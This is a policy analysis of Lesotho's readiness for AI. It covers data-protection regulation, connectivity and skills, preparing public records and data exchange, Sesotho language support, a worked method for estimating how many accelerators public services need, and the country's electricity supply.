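The policy's second objective is to develop legislation and ensure compliance. A strategy has to turn this into a task with a named person responsible and a deadline. Setting up the Data Protection Commission would be a good first task, since the law for it already exists. The budget, dates and targets in this example are invented.

| Element | Illustrative entry in the strategy |
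|---|---|
| Action | Appoint the Commission's six members and open its office |
| Owner | The minister responsible for home affairs |
| Budget | 2 million maloti to set up and 5 million a year to run, or 12 million (about $740,000) over two years |
| Deadline | Call for candidates by 31 January 2027; members in post by 31 May; office open by 30 September |
| Measure | By September 2029, the Commission has audited five public bodies and resolved 80 per cent of complaints within 90 days |

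The ICT ministry leads the AI strategy, but the Act gives the minister responsible for home affairs the task of advising the prime minister on whom to appoint. Unless the government has since moved that responsibility, a strategy that assigned this action to the ICT ministry would be giving it to the wrong ministry. The minister must also invite nominations through the media and the government Gazette, so outsiders can easily see whether the process has begun.

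Funding the Commission is also difficult. The Act lists only funds voted by Parliament as the Commission's income, so a donor may not be able to pay for it directly. The Commission must also submit its budget at least six months before the financial year ends on 31 March. Members appointed in May 2027 could meet the September deadline for 2028/29, but the government would need to include their first year's costs in the 2027/28 budget. The full strategy is likely to be finished too late for that budget, so this action should not wait for the strategy.

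"Commission established" would be a weak measure because appointing six members with no staff would satisfy it. Audits and resolved complaints would be better measures because they are harder to fake.

### Who can get online

Broadband coverage in Lesotho is 100 per cent, but only about 50 per cent of people regularly use the internet, which leaves roughly 1.15 million who do not. Ramashamole gave both percentages in the Government of Lesotho's *Lesotho Calls for Affordable Connectivity, Energy Access and Strong Digital Foundations* (Geneva, July 2026), and blamed affordability for much of the gap. Coverage means that a service is available where people live, partly by satellite in the remote mountains, whether or not they can afford data or own a suitable device.

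Nthabiseng Pule of UNDP told the 2025 internet forum that less than 5 per cent of the population had access to a laptop and 14 per cent had moderate digital skills, while most people had very low skills, Digital Watch reported. Women were less digitally skilled than men. An AI service that required a laptop would therefore exclude nearly everyone. A service offered through voice calls in Sesotho would reach many more people, but it would need software that understands the language well.

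Ramashamole said that people in some areas walk long distances to charge a phone. Pule mentioned ten mini-grids, small local electricity networks, that serve 10,000 households. If each household has about four people, that is 40,000 people, or less than 2 per cent of the population. The main grid supplies many more, so the national rate of access to electricity is higher. Pule gave a 2030 target of 75 to 100 per cent of the population, which the government could meet with a quarter of the population still lacking access.

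### Training under way and training under discussion

Lesotho's clearest progress on skills is in basic training. In June 2025 UNDP planned training centres in 40 villages, as many as its limited funds allowed. By March 2026 the country had 40 learning labs and 40 trained Digital Ambassadors, according to UNDP's *Global Partnerships for Local Impact* (2026). The ambassadors are teachers, religious leaders and other trusted local people. The chipmaker Intel trained them online to teach its introductory AI lessons, which suit villages with poor connections because they use puzzles and other offline activities to explain ideas such as computer vision, the ability of software to interpret images. UNDP does not say how many villagers have taken the lessons or what they learned.

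These lessons can help a farmer judge an AI tool's advice, but they will not prepare an official to check a data centre contract. The same partnership did more to prepare officials in Liberia, where it trained nearly 100 of them and helped a university design a master's degree in AI. Lesotho could reasonably ask for the same help.

Two planned academies might fill the gap, but on the public evidence neither is close to opening. Lesotho and UNDP are looking to establish an AI academy, according to ITWeb Africa's *Lesotho, UNDP solidify tech alliance*. Moorosi discussed it with Aissata De, a UNDP regional official, at a meeting in New York. Tech Africa News' *Lesotho and UNDP Deepen Partnership on Digital Transformation and AI Development* (2026) dates the meeting to 8 May 2026. The reports give no budget, site or opening date.

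The other is the Smart Africa Digital Academy. Lesotho joined the Smart Africa alliance in 2025, although the headline of the October 2026 announcement makes its membership sound new. The Government of Lesotho reported in that announcement only that efforts to set up the academy were under way. If both academies go ahead, the ICT ministry should divide the work between them so that they do not compete for the same trainers, perhaps by having one train officials and the other train technical staff.

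### How these weaknesses would surface later

The lack of a regulator would probably first cause trouble when a ministry wanted to use real records. Suppose the health ministry planned to use patient files to adapt an AI model on rented machines in South Africa. Cautious lawyers might hold up the project for months because there was no Commission to advise them. A less cautious ministry might send the files anyway, and the public would find out only after a leak. Outsiders should look for a published contract and a privacy assessment before such a project starts.

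The unfinished laws could raise the price of computing. Investors and suppliers may ask for government guarantees, or insist that disputes go to foreign courts, if they cannot tell what cybersecurity duties Lesotho will impose. Online services could also keep a paper step because officials doubt that electronic signatures are legally valid. Fewer people would use those services, and machines bought to run them would sit idle. Planners who estimated demand from the 100 per cent coverage figure would buy even more unused capacity, since only half as many people are regular users.

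Skills shortages are harder to spot from outside. One sign would be a data centre design that matches the size of a supplier's standard product, with no ministry calculation to support it.

Slow administration could cause problems even with good laws and trained staff. Lesotho News Agency reported that Thapeli Tjabane, the director general for ICT, wants to move the government's ICT work into a separate agency because, inside government, "it takes time to purchase even a litre of diesel". Many data centres rely on diesel generators when the grid fails. An agency with its own purchasing powers could keep the generators fuelled, but its spending would need to be audited.

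## Getting public data ready for AI

Lesotho started from a question about computing, but AI also needs records that computers can read. A rented AI model with no local data can explain how to treat a sick sheep, but not which households missed out on fertiliser last year if that information is in a district office's paper files. Ramashamole of the ICT ministry said at a workshop in July 2026 that online services and AI infrastructure "all depend on the right data ecosystem", the Government of Lesotho reported.

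Lesotho's schools fill in paper forms and send them to district offices, and temporary staff often type up the results. National figures arrive six to nine months later, after the school year has ended, according to DHIS2 (2026), the project whose software the education ministry is adopting. An AI tool using these figures to find pupils at risk of dropping out would identify many of them only after they had left.

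### Six steps from records to a usable dataset

The work starts with a list of the records the government holds. A useful entry gives the subject of the records, the office that keeps them, whether they are on paper, the date of the last update, and the number that identifies each person or place. The education ministry built its new system, LEMIS, on such a list, which covers 4,819 institutions from early childhood centres to colleges.

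Each dataset then needs an owner, one office that corrects errors and decides who may use the data. That office also needs staff who can run the system. Twenty-four education ministry staff spent three and a half weeks in March 2026 learning to do this, including making backups and recovering lost data.

Cleaning and digitising take the most labour. Staff type or scan the records, remove duplicates, agree on one spelling for each village and give every field a fixed meaning. LEMIS has 2,426 data elements, and if two schools interpret one of them differently, their figures for it will not be comparable. In May 2026 LEMIS was not yet live nationwide, and the ministry was about to print that year's forms.

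The Data Protection Act sets the outer limits on access to public data, and the data management policy that Moorosi signed in 2026 should fill in some of the detail. Ainembabazi describes a July 2025 workshop where more than 60 people compared the draft policy with the African Union's data framework. They recommended clearer categories of personal and sensitive data and better coordination between agencies. A survey held alongside the workshop found little understanding of the existing rules, and more than half of the respondents thought the rules were too old to deal with matters such as cloud computing. CIPESA's *Aligning Lesotho's Draft Data Management Policy with the AU Data Policy Framework* (2025) announced a second workshop for that October to check the resulting changes.

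The fifth step is to connect systems that need each other's data. Lesotho's clinics have already done this for HIV care. *From disease specific to universal health coverage in Lesotho*, by Maoeng, Bruce and colleagues, describes an electronic patient register that exchanges data with the pharmacy and laboratory systems.

Finally, someone has to check the data against an independent source. For example, a national survey once estimated that about 235,000 people were taking HIV drugs, while the health ministry's reporting system showed only about 150,000. Software trained on the lower figure would have badly underestimated how many drugs to order.

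### The Data Value Creation Blueprint

Lesotho could use the Data Value Creation Blueprint to decide which datasets go through these steps first. According to the Government of Lesotho's *Lesotho Is Taking a Leading Role in Advancing Digital Transformation*, the ICT ministry began the blueprint with Smart Africa and GIZ at the July workshop. Aretha Mare of Smart Africa said there that the alliance had selected Lesotho, alongside Senegal and Kenya, for its committed leadership and existing digital policy. This was a partner's polite explanation at an opening ceremony, and it is little evidence of the state of the records.

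The ministry presented a draft for validation two months later. Mabatho Lithebe, who introduced it, described four areas for participants to review, as the Government of Lesotho reported:

- the strategic framework, with the national vision and the findings of a study of the current data system
- the choice of uses, including a ranked national list and three to five flagship projects
- the infrastructure and shared platforms that those projects need, and the order in which to build them
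- a record of what participants approved, changed or postponed, with an owner and a deadline for each unfinished item

The ranking is based on a value-feasibility matrix, a grid that scores each proposed use by how much good it would do and how easily the country could carry it out. Linking birth records to school enrolment, for instance, might score well on both. Predicting disease outbreaks might be more valuable but would have to wait for better clinic data.

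This is a sensible way to choose, and a limit of five flagships forces the government to leave things out. But the government does not appear to have published the draft or the ranked list, so outsiders who know the selection method still can't see what it has chosen.

It also does not appear to have described any formal link with the UN Blueprint, though the longer name that Whitehead uses for the UN method suggests one. The practical case for a link is strong because the ICT ministry leads both efforts, and the third part of the data draft covers what infrastructure the flagship projects need, which is close to what Phase One has to find out about computing. The simplest solution would be for the Phase One team to use the flagship list as its first set of services to estimate. If the two teams choose projects separately, Lesotho could prepare school records for AI while it sizes its computers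 for hospital scans. Readers can check whether the same projects appear in both documents.

### Exchanging data between agencies

From 20 to 23 October 2026, the ICT ministry and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, held a workshop in Berea district to plan a pilot of a National Data Exchange. The Government of Lesotho said participants would assess which ministries were ready to join, choose the first uses and draw up a roadmap.

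The exchange would run on X-Road, open-source software that Estonia developed. Each agency keeps its own database and runs a server that encrypts, signs and logs every request. If the social development ministry needs to confirm a child's birth, its server queries the civil registry's server and receives only that answer. There is no central copy of everyone's records to steal, and the logs show who requested what.

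Services for children come first. An earlier UNICEF workshop looked at how digital systems could support birth registration, education, healthcare and social protection (TechAfrica News, *Today's Bulletin*, 2026). These services are good candidates because the same child appears in the records of all four, but a leak would be particularly harmful. Ramashamole said in late 2025 that the ministry would develop its own safeguards with UNICEF (Kafembe, *Lesotho's Digital Public Infrastructure drive*, 2025).

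X-Road suits an AI assistant that needs to look up one person's entitlement, but it is less suited to training, which usually needs thousands of records at once. For that, an agency would have to prepare a separate extract without names, under its own rules. X-Road also passes on any errors in the records.

Agencies can match records reliably only if they use the same number for the same person. Lesotho is better placed to do this than many poor countries. The civil registry issues a personal number when it registers a birth (Keketsi, 2026, *CRVS- Social Protection Integration*), and 90 per cent of citizens aged 16 and over hold an identity card, according to Independent News Eswatini. More than 81 per cent of children under five are registered. The national register for social assistance, NISSA, covers over 90 per cent of households. Keketsi describes the civil registry as already integrated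 with NISSA but schedules deeper integration for 2026 to 2028, so the present link is probably partial.

The people missing from these systems are often those who most need public services. Keketsi notes that poor households in remote areas have lacked both legal identity and access to services. According to the Government of Lesotho, a digital identity pilot for about 10,000 people, due to start in April 2026, required a valid identity document and a registered SIM card, so it would not have reached these households.

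### The proposal on fragmented data

Lesotho has also taken the problem to the UN. In Geneva, Majara proposed a "Framework for AI-Ready Unstructured and Fragmented Data". She argued that many African countries have data, but not in a form ready for AI. She wanted global governance to help turn public records into safe, locally useful resources, according to the Government of Lesotho.

Unstructured data and fragmented data are separate problems. Unstructured data, such as a scanned letter or a recording of a village meeting, has no fixed fields. Fragmented data may be well organized, but different offices hold different pieces of it. AI is making the first problem easier to solve because current models can extract names and dates from many scanned forms, although someone still has to check the results. Solving the second depends mostly on whether ministries agree to share their data, which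 an international framework cannot force them to do.

A framework could still help with common formats, template agreements for sharing data, and money for digitising. It should also settle whether a foreign company that helps digitise a country's records may use them to train its own models. In a short statement, Majara sets out the need but does not say what the framework would require or who would pay for it.

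### Farm records, from paper to dataset

Lesotho has already tried to build a dataset of its farmers, through a $400,000 project that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) ran with the agriculture ministry from 2019 to 2021. Before that, the government had no database of all the country's farmers, according to FAO's *Developing Lesotho's first ever electronic Farmer Registry* (2021). Data collectors visited homes in two of the ten districts, entered the answers offline and uploaded them later. A household counted as farming if it used livestock or land, even borrowed land, for income or for its own food.

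FAO's *Establishment of a Lesotho National Farmer Registry and Electronic Voucher Management System* (2022) reports that the pilot registered 11,349 farmers. FAO had hoped that 75,000 would receive services through the system, but by the end nobody had used the data to select farmers for support. The registry still had no link to the national database, and FAO left the next national budget to cover the cost of extending the registry. The report also gives 11,349 as the number of farmers in one passage and the number of households in another, so anyone using the figure to plan seed deliveries would need to know which is right.

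The registry, part of a system called LIAMIS, did outlive the project. LENA's *Extension Officers Gain Skills on Digital Farmer Registration* describes a later five-day course on it in Quthing, a district outside the pilot. But Open Source For You's *Lesotho Builds National Farmer Registry With Open Source Joget* reports the launch of another national registry, the Lesotho Farmers Portal, which covers all ten districts and uses national identity numbers. The article relies on statements from the companies involved, gives no number of farmers and does not mention LIAMIS. The portal may have replaced the older system or taken over its data. If the ministry runs both separately, it has added to the fragmentation that Majara complained about in Geneva.

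The table shows what happens to the paper cards of one imaginary farm office at each of the six steps. The figures are invented, except the ten home visits a day, which FAO's collectors achieved in 2021.

| Step | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List | Count the household cards and note what they record | 1,000 cards |
| Assign an owner | Name the officer who corrects errors | One person to contact |
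| Clean and digitise | Type each card in 10 minutes and remove 60 duplicates; spend nine days visiting the 90 households with no identity number | 940 households, 920 of them with a number |
| Set access rules | Let local officers see full records; give AI developers only crops, livestock and village | Two versions of the data |
| Connect | Check the 920 numbers against the identity register | 900 matches and 40 households to resolve by hand |
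| Test | Revisit 100 households chosen at random | 12 with the wrong crop or field |

The typing alone would take one clerk about 170 hours, or more than four weeks. The test suggests that between 7 and 20 per cent of all the records are wrong. Records with that many errors may be good enough for deciding which valleys need maize seed, but not for stopping a family's subsidy. The 40 unmatched households are likely to be poorer or more remote than the rest, so an AI system built only on the other 900 would serve them worse.

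### How well AI handles Sesotho

A farmer will probably ask such a system questions in Sesotho. The language has several million speakers, more of them in South Africa than in Lesotho, and the two countries spell it differently. For example, the word for cattle is *likhomo* in Lesotho and *dikgomo* in South Africa. A model trained mainly on South African text may interpret a Lesotho farmer's question correctly but reply in spelling that looks foreign to the farmer. A simple search for one spelling will also miss records that use the other.

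Sesotho speech data is scarcer than text. One of the main public collections, the South African NCHLT corpus, has more than 50 hours of Sesotho, whereas developers can train English systems on many thousands of hours. The Sesotho recordings are mostly of volunteers reading short phrases from a screen, which sounds little like someone describing a sick cow over a poor phone line with some English words mixed in.

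Several public tests of AI models include Sesotho. FLORES-200 tests translation and Belebele tests reading. IrokoBench, presented at a conference in 2025, tests knowledge, mathematics and logic, and models did much worse on it in African languages than in English. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are probably much better. But none of these tests shows whether a model gives safe advice on sheep dip in Lesotho's spelling of Sesotho.

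Lesotho could build its own test fairly cheaply. Extension officers, nurses and clerks could collect 600 real questions, 200 from each group, and record half of them as speech from people in all ten districts. If each question took 10 minutes to prepare, 20 for a specialist to write a reference answer and 10 for a second person to check it, the work would take 400 hours, or ten weeks for one full-time worker. If a model answered 80 per cent of the questions correctly, the margin of error on its score would be about 3 percentage points overall and 5 or 6 within each group. The government should keep some of the questions secret, so that suppliers cannot train their models on the answers, and run the test again before each purchase.

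### Where the work can fail

When agencies lack a common identifier, staff match people by name and village, and confuse neighbours who share a surname. Outsiders can see the problem when two ministries publish different totals for the same group, or when clinics and schools keep asking families for documents the state already holds.

A missing legal basis for sharing data is harder to see, because officials may email spreadsheets to each other instead. If the X-Road pilot launches without a published agreement listing the fields each ministry will share and the purpose of each exchange, that would suggest the legal basis is missing.

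The most likely failure is that nobody will pay to keep the data current as farmers plant new crops and children change schools. FAO's registry faced this risk in 2022, when its extension depended on the national budget. Readers can check whether the agriculture ministry's budget has a yearly line for maintenance and when the dataset was last updated.

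## Estimating how much computing Lesotho needs

Very little about Phase One is public. It had begun by 25 September 2026, when Whitehead reported it as part of a national compute effort. The government does not appear to have named the body in charge, set a deadline, published a budget or said what the phase should produce. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) said Lesotho's entry question was access to compute, but did not mention Phase One in its description of the launch session.

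| Question | Public record | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does Phase One cover? | National compute, with needs before construction | The state's own demand for AI computing |
| Who does the work? | Nothing | The ICT ministry, with help from ODET |
| When does it end? | Nothing | Around the start of 2027 |
| What does it produce? | Nothing | An estimate that the Data Centre Blueprint can use |

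The right-hand column is inference. The timing, for example, is inferred from the strategy. If ministers are to see the strategy's cost tables by mid-2027, planners need to know some months earlier how many machines to include.

At the August workshop in Maseru, ICT minister Nthati Moorosi spoke of a blueprint for "the compute component", by which she meant the design of a national data centre, according to the Government of Lesotho. This suggests that the ministry treats computing and a data centre as one subject. Phase One will be more useful if it separates them. A ministry that needs a lot of AI computing can rent machines elsewhere without building a data centre, while one that needs a data centre for tax records and backups could equip it with hardly any accelerators.

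Lesotho already has high-performance computing systems, which are built for heavy scientific calculation. LENA's *Moorosi Advances Lesotho's Digital Infrastructure and Data Centre Agenda at UN Meeting* (2026) reports that a UN fund financed by India paid to upgrade them. Moorosi called the support a strong foundation for hosting and processing the country's own digital services. The article does not give the number or type of processors, and scientific machines often have few accelerators or none, so Phase One should start by counting the existing hardware and measuring how heavily it is used.

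### The OECD's framework and newer UN guidance

The OECD published a framework for this kind of planning in 2023, under a title that adds a fourth blueprint to the three Lesotho already has. OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* divides a national plan into three dimensions:

- capacity, which covers the computing available and how much of it people use
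- effectiveness, which covers people, policy, innovation and access
- resilience, which covers security, sovereignty and sustainability

For Lesotho, capacity means the accelerators that ministries and universities can access, at home or abroad. Effectiveness can reduce the useful number, since ten accelerators are of little use to a ministry without staff who can run them. Resilience can increase it, because a service that must keep working through a cyberattack or a dispute with a foreign supplier needs a second set of machines somewhere else.

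The framework is old by the standards of AI. When it was written, the OECD found that no country had good data on its AI computing or a targeted plan for it, so there were no successful national plans to copy. One of the three chairs of the expert group behind the work was a vice president at Nvidia, the largest seller of accelerators, which has an obvious interest in governments planning to buy more. However, the framework covers use as well as supply, and a government that measures use will soon notice idle machines.

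The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body, gave newer advice in November 2026. It found that countries can build AI capacity in several ways and do not have to develop the most advanced models, according to the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN's innovation network, UNIN. Applications designed for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that the panel recommends adapting existing technology, and testing models in local languages and dialects before public services use them.

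This advice has a large effect on the estimate, because adapting and running existing models takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train a new one. It may well reach Lesotho's planners, since UNIN lists the brief under ODET. Someone still has to calculate how many machines Lesotho needs, because neither the panel's general advice nor the OECD's three dimensions provides that number.

### From a list of uses to a number of machines

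The arithmetic starts with a list of specific services. "Agriculture" has no number of users, whereas a chatbot for livestock farmers does.

Planners then need to set aside the work that doesn't require accelerators. Email, payroll, websites, databases and backups run on ordinary processors and disks, and the amounts of data can be small. If each of the 4,819 institutions in the education ministry's new system filled in all 2,426 data elements, the resulting 11.7 million values would fit on a cheap memory stick. Medical images need more room, but 100,000 chest X-rays at 20 megabytes each would take up 2 terabytes, or about one ordinary hard disk. A government may have good reasons to build secure storage, but it should not count that storage as demand for AI.

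The remaining work is inference and training, which planners should estimate separately. For a service that answers questions in text, the calculation is:

accelerators = (users × questions per week × tokens per question ÷ seconds in a week) × peak factor ÷ tokens per second that one accelerator can process

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. In English, 1,000 tokens are roughly 750 words. The peak factor is the load at the busiest moments divided by the average load.

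Some AI services need very little computing. Suppose Lesotho's hospitals used software to check those 100,000 X-rays for tuberculosis, and each image took one second of accelerator time. Over 250 working days, that is 400 images a day, which one accelerator would finish in under seven minutes.

### An illustration: the farming chatbot

The government provided a suitable example on 20 October 2026, a chatbot to give farmers information and advice. Moorosi announced it while opening a national event on science, technology and innovation. The headline of the Government of Lesotho release refers to several chatbots that have already been developed, but the first sentence describes only one, which the government "is developing". The government does not appear to have published the expected number of users, the model behind the chatbot or where it will run, so all the inputs below are assumptions.

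Assume that 200,000 people each ask five questions a week, and that each question uses 1,500 tokens. That could be 100 for the question itself, 1,100 for the chatbot's instructions and extracts from farming manuals, and 300 for the reply. Assume also that peak demand is five times the average, and that one accelerator can process 2,500 tokens a second.

- 200,000 users × 5 questions × 1,500 tokens = 1.5 billion tokens a week
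- 1.5 billion ÷ 604,800 seconds = about 2,480 tokens a second on average
- 2,480 × 5 = 12,400 tokens a second at the peak
- 12,400 ÷ 2,500 = 4.96, which rounds up to 5 accelerators

Five accelerators is the minimum, and it requires every chip to run at full speed at the peak. Engineers usually leave spare capacity, because answers slow down sharply as machines approach their limit. If they plan to use at most 70 per cent of each accelerator's speed, the chatbot needs eight, plus one to cover for any under repair. These nine would have an average utilisation of 11 per cent, which is the share of the available time they would spend doing useful work.

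The assumed speed is now too low. It is roughly right for chips released in 2022 running a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). In April 2025 benchmark results from the industry consortium MLCommons, a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 accelerators produced about 98,000 tokens a second with a model of that size, or around 12,000 per chip. At that speed the chatbot needs two accelerators instead of five. Benchmark teams tune their software carefully and keep the machines fully supplied with requests, so a real service might reach only half that speed and need three, though chips sold in 2026 are faster than the B200.

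The benchmark counts only the tokens a model writes, which take more computing than the ones it reads. In this example the model reads four-fifths of the tokens, so even two or three accelerators is probably an overestimate. But the chatbot may need more tokens in Sesotho than in English. Developers build the list of possible tokens mostly from languages with plenty of text, and models tend to break words from other languages into smaller pieces. If Sesotho took twice as many tokens, the original five accelerators would become ten.

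### Which assumptions matter most

Each input multiplies the others, so doubling any of them doubles the answer, but some inputs could plausibly be further off than others. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the original speed of 2,500 tokens a second, except where a different model size changes it. The results do not include spare capacity.

| Assumption | Low case | Original case | High case |
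|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 75,000: 2 accelerators | 200,000: 5 | 1.2 million: 30 |
| Model size | A tenth as large: 1 | 70 billion parameters: 5 | Ten times as large: 50 |
| Tokens per question | 500: 2 | 1,500: 5 | 15,000: 50 |
| Peak compared with average | Twice: 2 | Five times: 5 | Ten times: 10 |

Peak demand matters least here, although engineers often focus on it. Planners can also reduce it. If the ministry warned of an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, thousands of farmers might ask about it within an hour, but most could wait half a minute for a reply. The chatbot could also store one checked answer and send it to everyone who asked the same question.

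Model size matters far more, and the government can choose it. A model's speed falls roughly in proportion to the number of parameters it uses for each token. Many recent models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, so total size can be a poor guide to their speed. A small model that gives good answers about sheep and maize may serve farmers as well as a larger one that can also write legal contracts. The government can test models of different sizes on the same questions in Sesotho and choose the smallest one that answers them safely.

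The number of tokens per question depends on how the chatbot works. Some models write pages of hidden reasoning before a short reply, and others search several sources and check their own work. Either could easily use 15,000 tokens on one question. That may be worthwhile for a farmer deciding whether to slaughter a sick herd, but not for one asking when a market is held.

Of these assumptions, the government has the least control over the number of users, and 200,000 looks high. The World Bank's *Overview* of Lesotho puts the population at over 2.4 million. About 1.2 million people regularly go online, and the chatbot would need about one in six of them. Boechat reports that 16.2 per cent of working-age people across the Global South used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, between April and June 2026. If about 1.5 million people in Lesotho are of working age and the same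 share applies, about 240,000 of them use generative AI. A single farming service would have to attract most of that number every week. The 75,000 in the table is the number of farmers FAO had hoped to serve through its registry.

The chatbot would need only one accelerator, idle nearly all the time, if every assumption were set to its low case, and about 6,000 if every assumption were set to its high case. Somebody who wanted either answer could reach it without making an arithmetical mistake, so the assumptions deserve more scrutiny than the total.

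### Adding services together

Lesotho will presumably want more than one AI service. Suppose that 5,000 officials use an assistant to draft and summarise documents, each making 20 requests of 3,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. That averages about 10,400 tokens a second during office hours. If peak demand is twice the average, the assistant needs nine accelerators, each processing 2,500 tokens a second. That is nearly twice as many as the farming chatbot needs, for a fortieth of the users. A government that bases its estimate only on its most visible public service could miss this demand.

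Adding the two peaks gives 14 accelerators. But if farmers ask most of their questions in the evening, after officials have gone home, the services can share machines and about ten will be enough. Planners should therefore add up demand hour by hour. They also need to check whether ministries already pay for such an assistant as part of their office software. If so, it runs on someone else's accelerators, and the state should count that demand only if it intends to move the assistant to the machines it is planning.

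### Adapting a model and training one from scratch

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six calculations per parameter for each token of training text. Adapting a small existing model with 8 billion parameters to Sesotho, using 1 billion tokens, would therefore take 48 billion billion calculations. That is probably more good Sesotho text than developers could easily collect. An accelerator that manages 400 trillion calculations a second would finish in 33 hours, and eight of them would finish in about four hours.

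Developers rarely adapt a model well on the first attempt. Twenty attempts would take about 670 hours of accelerator time, which the chatbot's nine accelerators could provide in nine or ten nights, while most farmers are asleep. Adapting a model to Sesotho is therefore a weak reason to buy more machines. The scarce inputs are Sesotho text and people who can judge the results.

Training a large model from scratch takes far more computing than adapting an existing one. The American technology company Meta used about 31 million hours of accelerator time to train the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model in 2024, on up to 16,000 accelerators. The chatbot's nine accelerators would need almost 400 years to do the same work. By the rule of thumb, training the model took nearly 800,000 times as many calculations as one round of the Sesotho adaptation. None of the priorities in Lesotho's AI Policy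 depends on the country building a model like this, because the government can download a capable one for free and adapt it.

Lesotho would do better to test existing models thoroughly, and perhaps to join its neighbours in improving one, than to train its own. A country that relies on foreign models does rely on foreign decisions about what they know and how they behave. The UN panel's findings give this concern some weight, because users can get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, according to UNIN. But a new model trained on the same small amount of Sesotho text would have the same weakness.

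### How an estimate can go wrong

An estimate is sounder if it gives one total for services that have a responsible office, usable data and a budget, and a separate total for the rest. Otherwise it is easy to count services that nobody is about to run. If a workshop produces thirty ideas for using AI and each is assigned ten accelerators, the country appears to need 300, even though most of the ideas will lack data, staff or money for years. The farming chatbot would probably belong in the second total for now, because the government had not finished it in October and has not shown how many farmers want it.

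An estimate can also go out of date before the machines arrive, because the cost of a given AI task has been falling very quickly. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of using models that match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, and prices for a given level of ability have continued to fall since. Part of the decline comes from better chips and from smaller models that do the work of larger ones, both of which reduce the number of accelerators a service needs. Another part comes from competition between suppliers, which lowers prices without reducing the number of accelerators needed.

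Suppose a chatbot service runs on five accelerators. Over three years, the number of users triples, while the computing needed for each answer halves every year. The service then needs three-eighths of its original computing, which two accelerators can supply. A planner who allowed for the growth in users but ignored the fall in computing per answer would have ordered 15.

Cheaper computing also encourages people to use more of it. The same farmer might start sending photographs of diseased leaves, or talking to the chatbot for ten minutes instead of typing one line, so it would be just as wrong to assume that demand will dwindle. Planners can therefore estimate only the next two or three years in detail and repeat the calculation every year using measured use.

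The desire for prestige is the hardest source of error to remove, because the people it affects seldom see it as an error. Announcing a national data centre brings more prestige than announcing a contract to rent nine chips. The temptation is particularly strong for Lesotho, which wants to sell computing as well as use it. LENA reported that in May 2026 Moorosi presented the country at the UN as a destination for hyperscalers (companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, that run enormous data centres), regional operators and development banks.

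The site planned for the Kobong project is tens of thousands of times larger than Lesotho's public services require. The $6.2 billion covers hydropower, solar power and batteries as well as a data centre for regional and international customers, according to *Lesotho's Mountain Gamble* (2026), an article on africa.com. The planned 1,200 megawatts of hydropower alone could run around 600,000 accelerators, at roughly 2 kilowatts each including cooling. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding. Feasibility studies and financing have yet to come, and nobody expects construction to start before 2029. Selling computing abroad may be good business for Lesotho, but that depends on what foreign customers agree to pay, so it should have its own forecast. If planners combine it with the state's needs, they will be using services such as a hospital's X-ray software to help justify a site built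 mostly for customers abroad.

Estimates can also be too low. A team that tests the chatbot with short typed questions in English will underestimate the computing needed for long spoken questions in Sesotho. Farmers would then get slow replies or failed calls at busy times, and many would not try again. An underestimate is usually cheaper to correct than an overestimate, if the government can add rented machines within days.

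### Figures that would allow an outside check

Lesotho could publish its estimate without revealing anything sensitive. An outsider would need:

- each service on the list, with the office responsible, the number of current users and the number expected in each year
- questions per user and tokens per question, with a note of whether officials measured them or guessed, and in which language
- the model, the type of accelerator and the speed that the two achieved together in a test
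- the peak factor, the spare capacity and the expected utilisation
- storage and ordinary government IT, in separate totals
- the machines that Lesotho already has, including the upgraded scientific ones, and how busy they are
- any capacity meant for foreign or commercial customers

If the government publishes only a total, readers can still check it roughly by working backwards. For example, if it said public services needed 500 accelerators, and each processed 2,500 tokens a second at 1,500 tokens per question, those machines could answer about 830 questions a second, or 72 million a day. That is about 30 questions a day for every person in Lesotho, including the half who do not regularly go online, so the government would have to explain what else the machines were for.

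## What power and water allow

The nine accelerators in the farming chatbot example would draw about 18 kilowatts including cooling, which any substation in Lesotho could supply. A data centre is harder to supply because Lesotho imports about half its electricity and a treaty commits much of its highland water to South Africa.

### The electricity balance

Lesotho is short of both generating capacity, measured in megawatts (MW), and electricity supplied over time, measured in gigawatt-hours (GWh). One GWh is 1 MW flowing for 1,000 hours. At the end of the 2023/24 financial year, the country had 104.7 MW of generating capacity, half its record peak demand, according to the Government of Lesotho's 2025 plan, *National Energy Compact for the Kingdom of Lesotho*. The 'Muela hydropower station accounts for 72 MW and the Ramarothole solar plant for 30 MW. The Lesotho Highlands Development Authority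 (LHDA), which runs 'Muela, keeps monthly records of the station's output and of national demand.

| Measure | Figure | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 209.6 MW | Highest from 2012/13 to 2023/24 | Government of Lesotho |
| Electricity used | 879.5 GWh | 2023 | LHDA |
| Output of 'Muela | 470.6 GWh | 2023 | LHDA |
| Imports | 475.8 GWh | Latest year to 2024 | Government of Lesotho |
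| Price of imports | 11.4 US cents per kilowatt-hour | Latest year to 2024 | Government of Lesotho |

The two sources do not fully agree. The LHDA recorded lower peaks of 180 MW in July 2023 and 189 MW a year later. The compact gives total domestic output as only 48.8 GWh a year, about a tenth of what 'Muela alone produced, so the figure appears to have a misplaced decimal point.

Lesotho imports electricity from Eskom, South Africa's state utility, and EDM, its Mozambican counterpart. Newsday (2026) reported that the imports from Eskom alone cost more than 600 million maloti (about $37 million) a year. Power from 'Muela is far cheaper. In 2023 the national utility, the Lesotho Electricity Company (LEC), paid the LHDA about 54 million maloti for the station's output, or less than one US cent per kilowatt-hour.

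A new data centre would not get that price, because 'Muela has almost no power to spare. It exported 47 megawatt-hours in 2023, enough to supply the country for about half an hour. Any large new customer would run on imported power, even if its owners advertised it as hydropowered, so cost estimates should use the import price.

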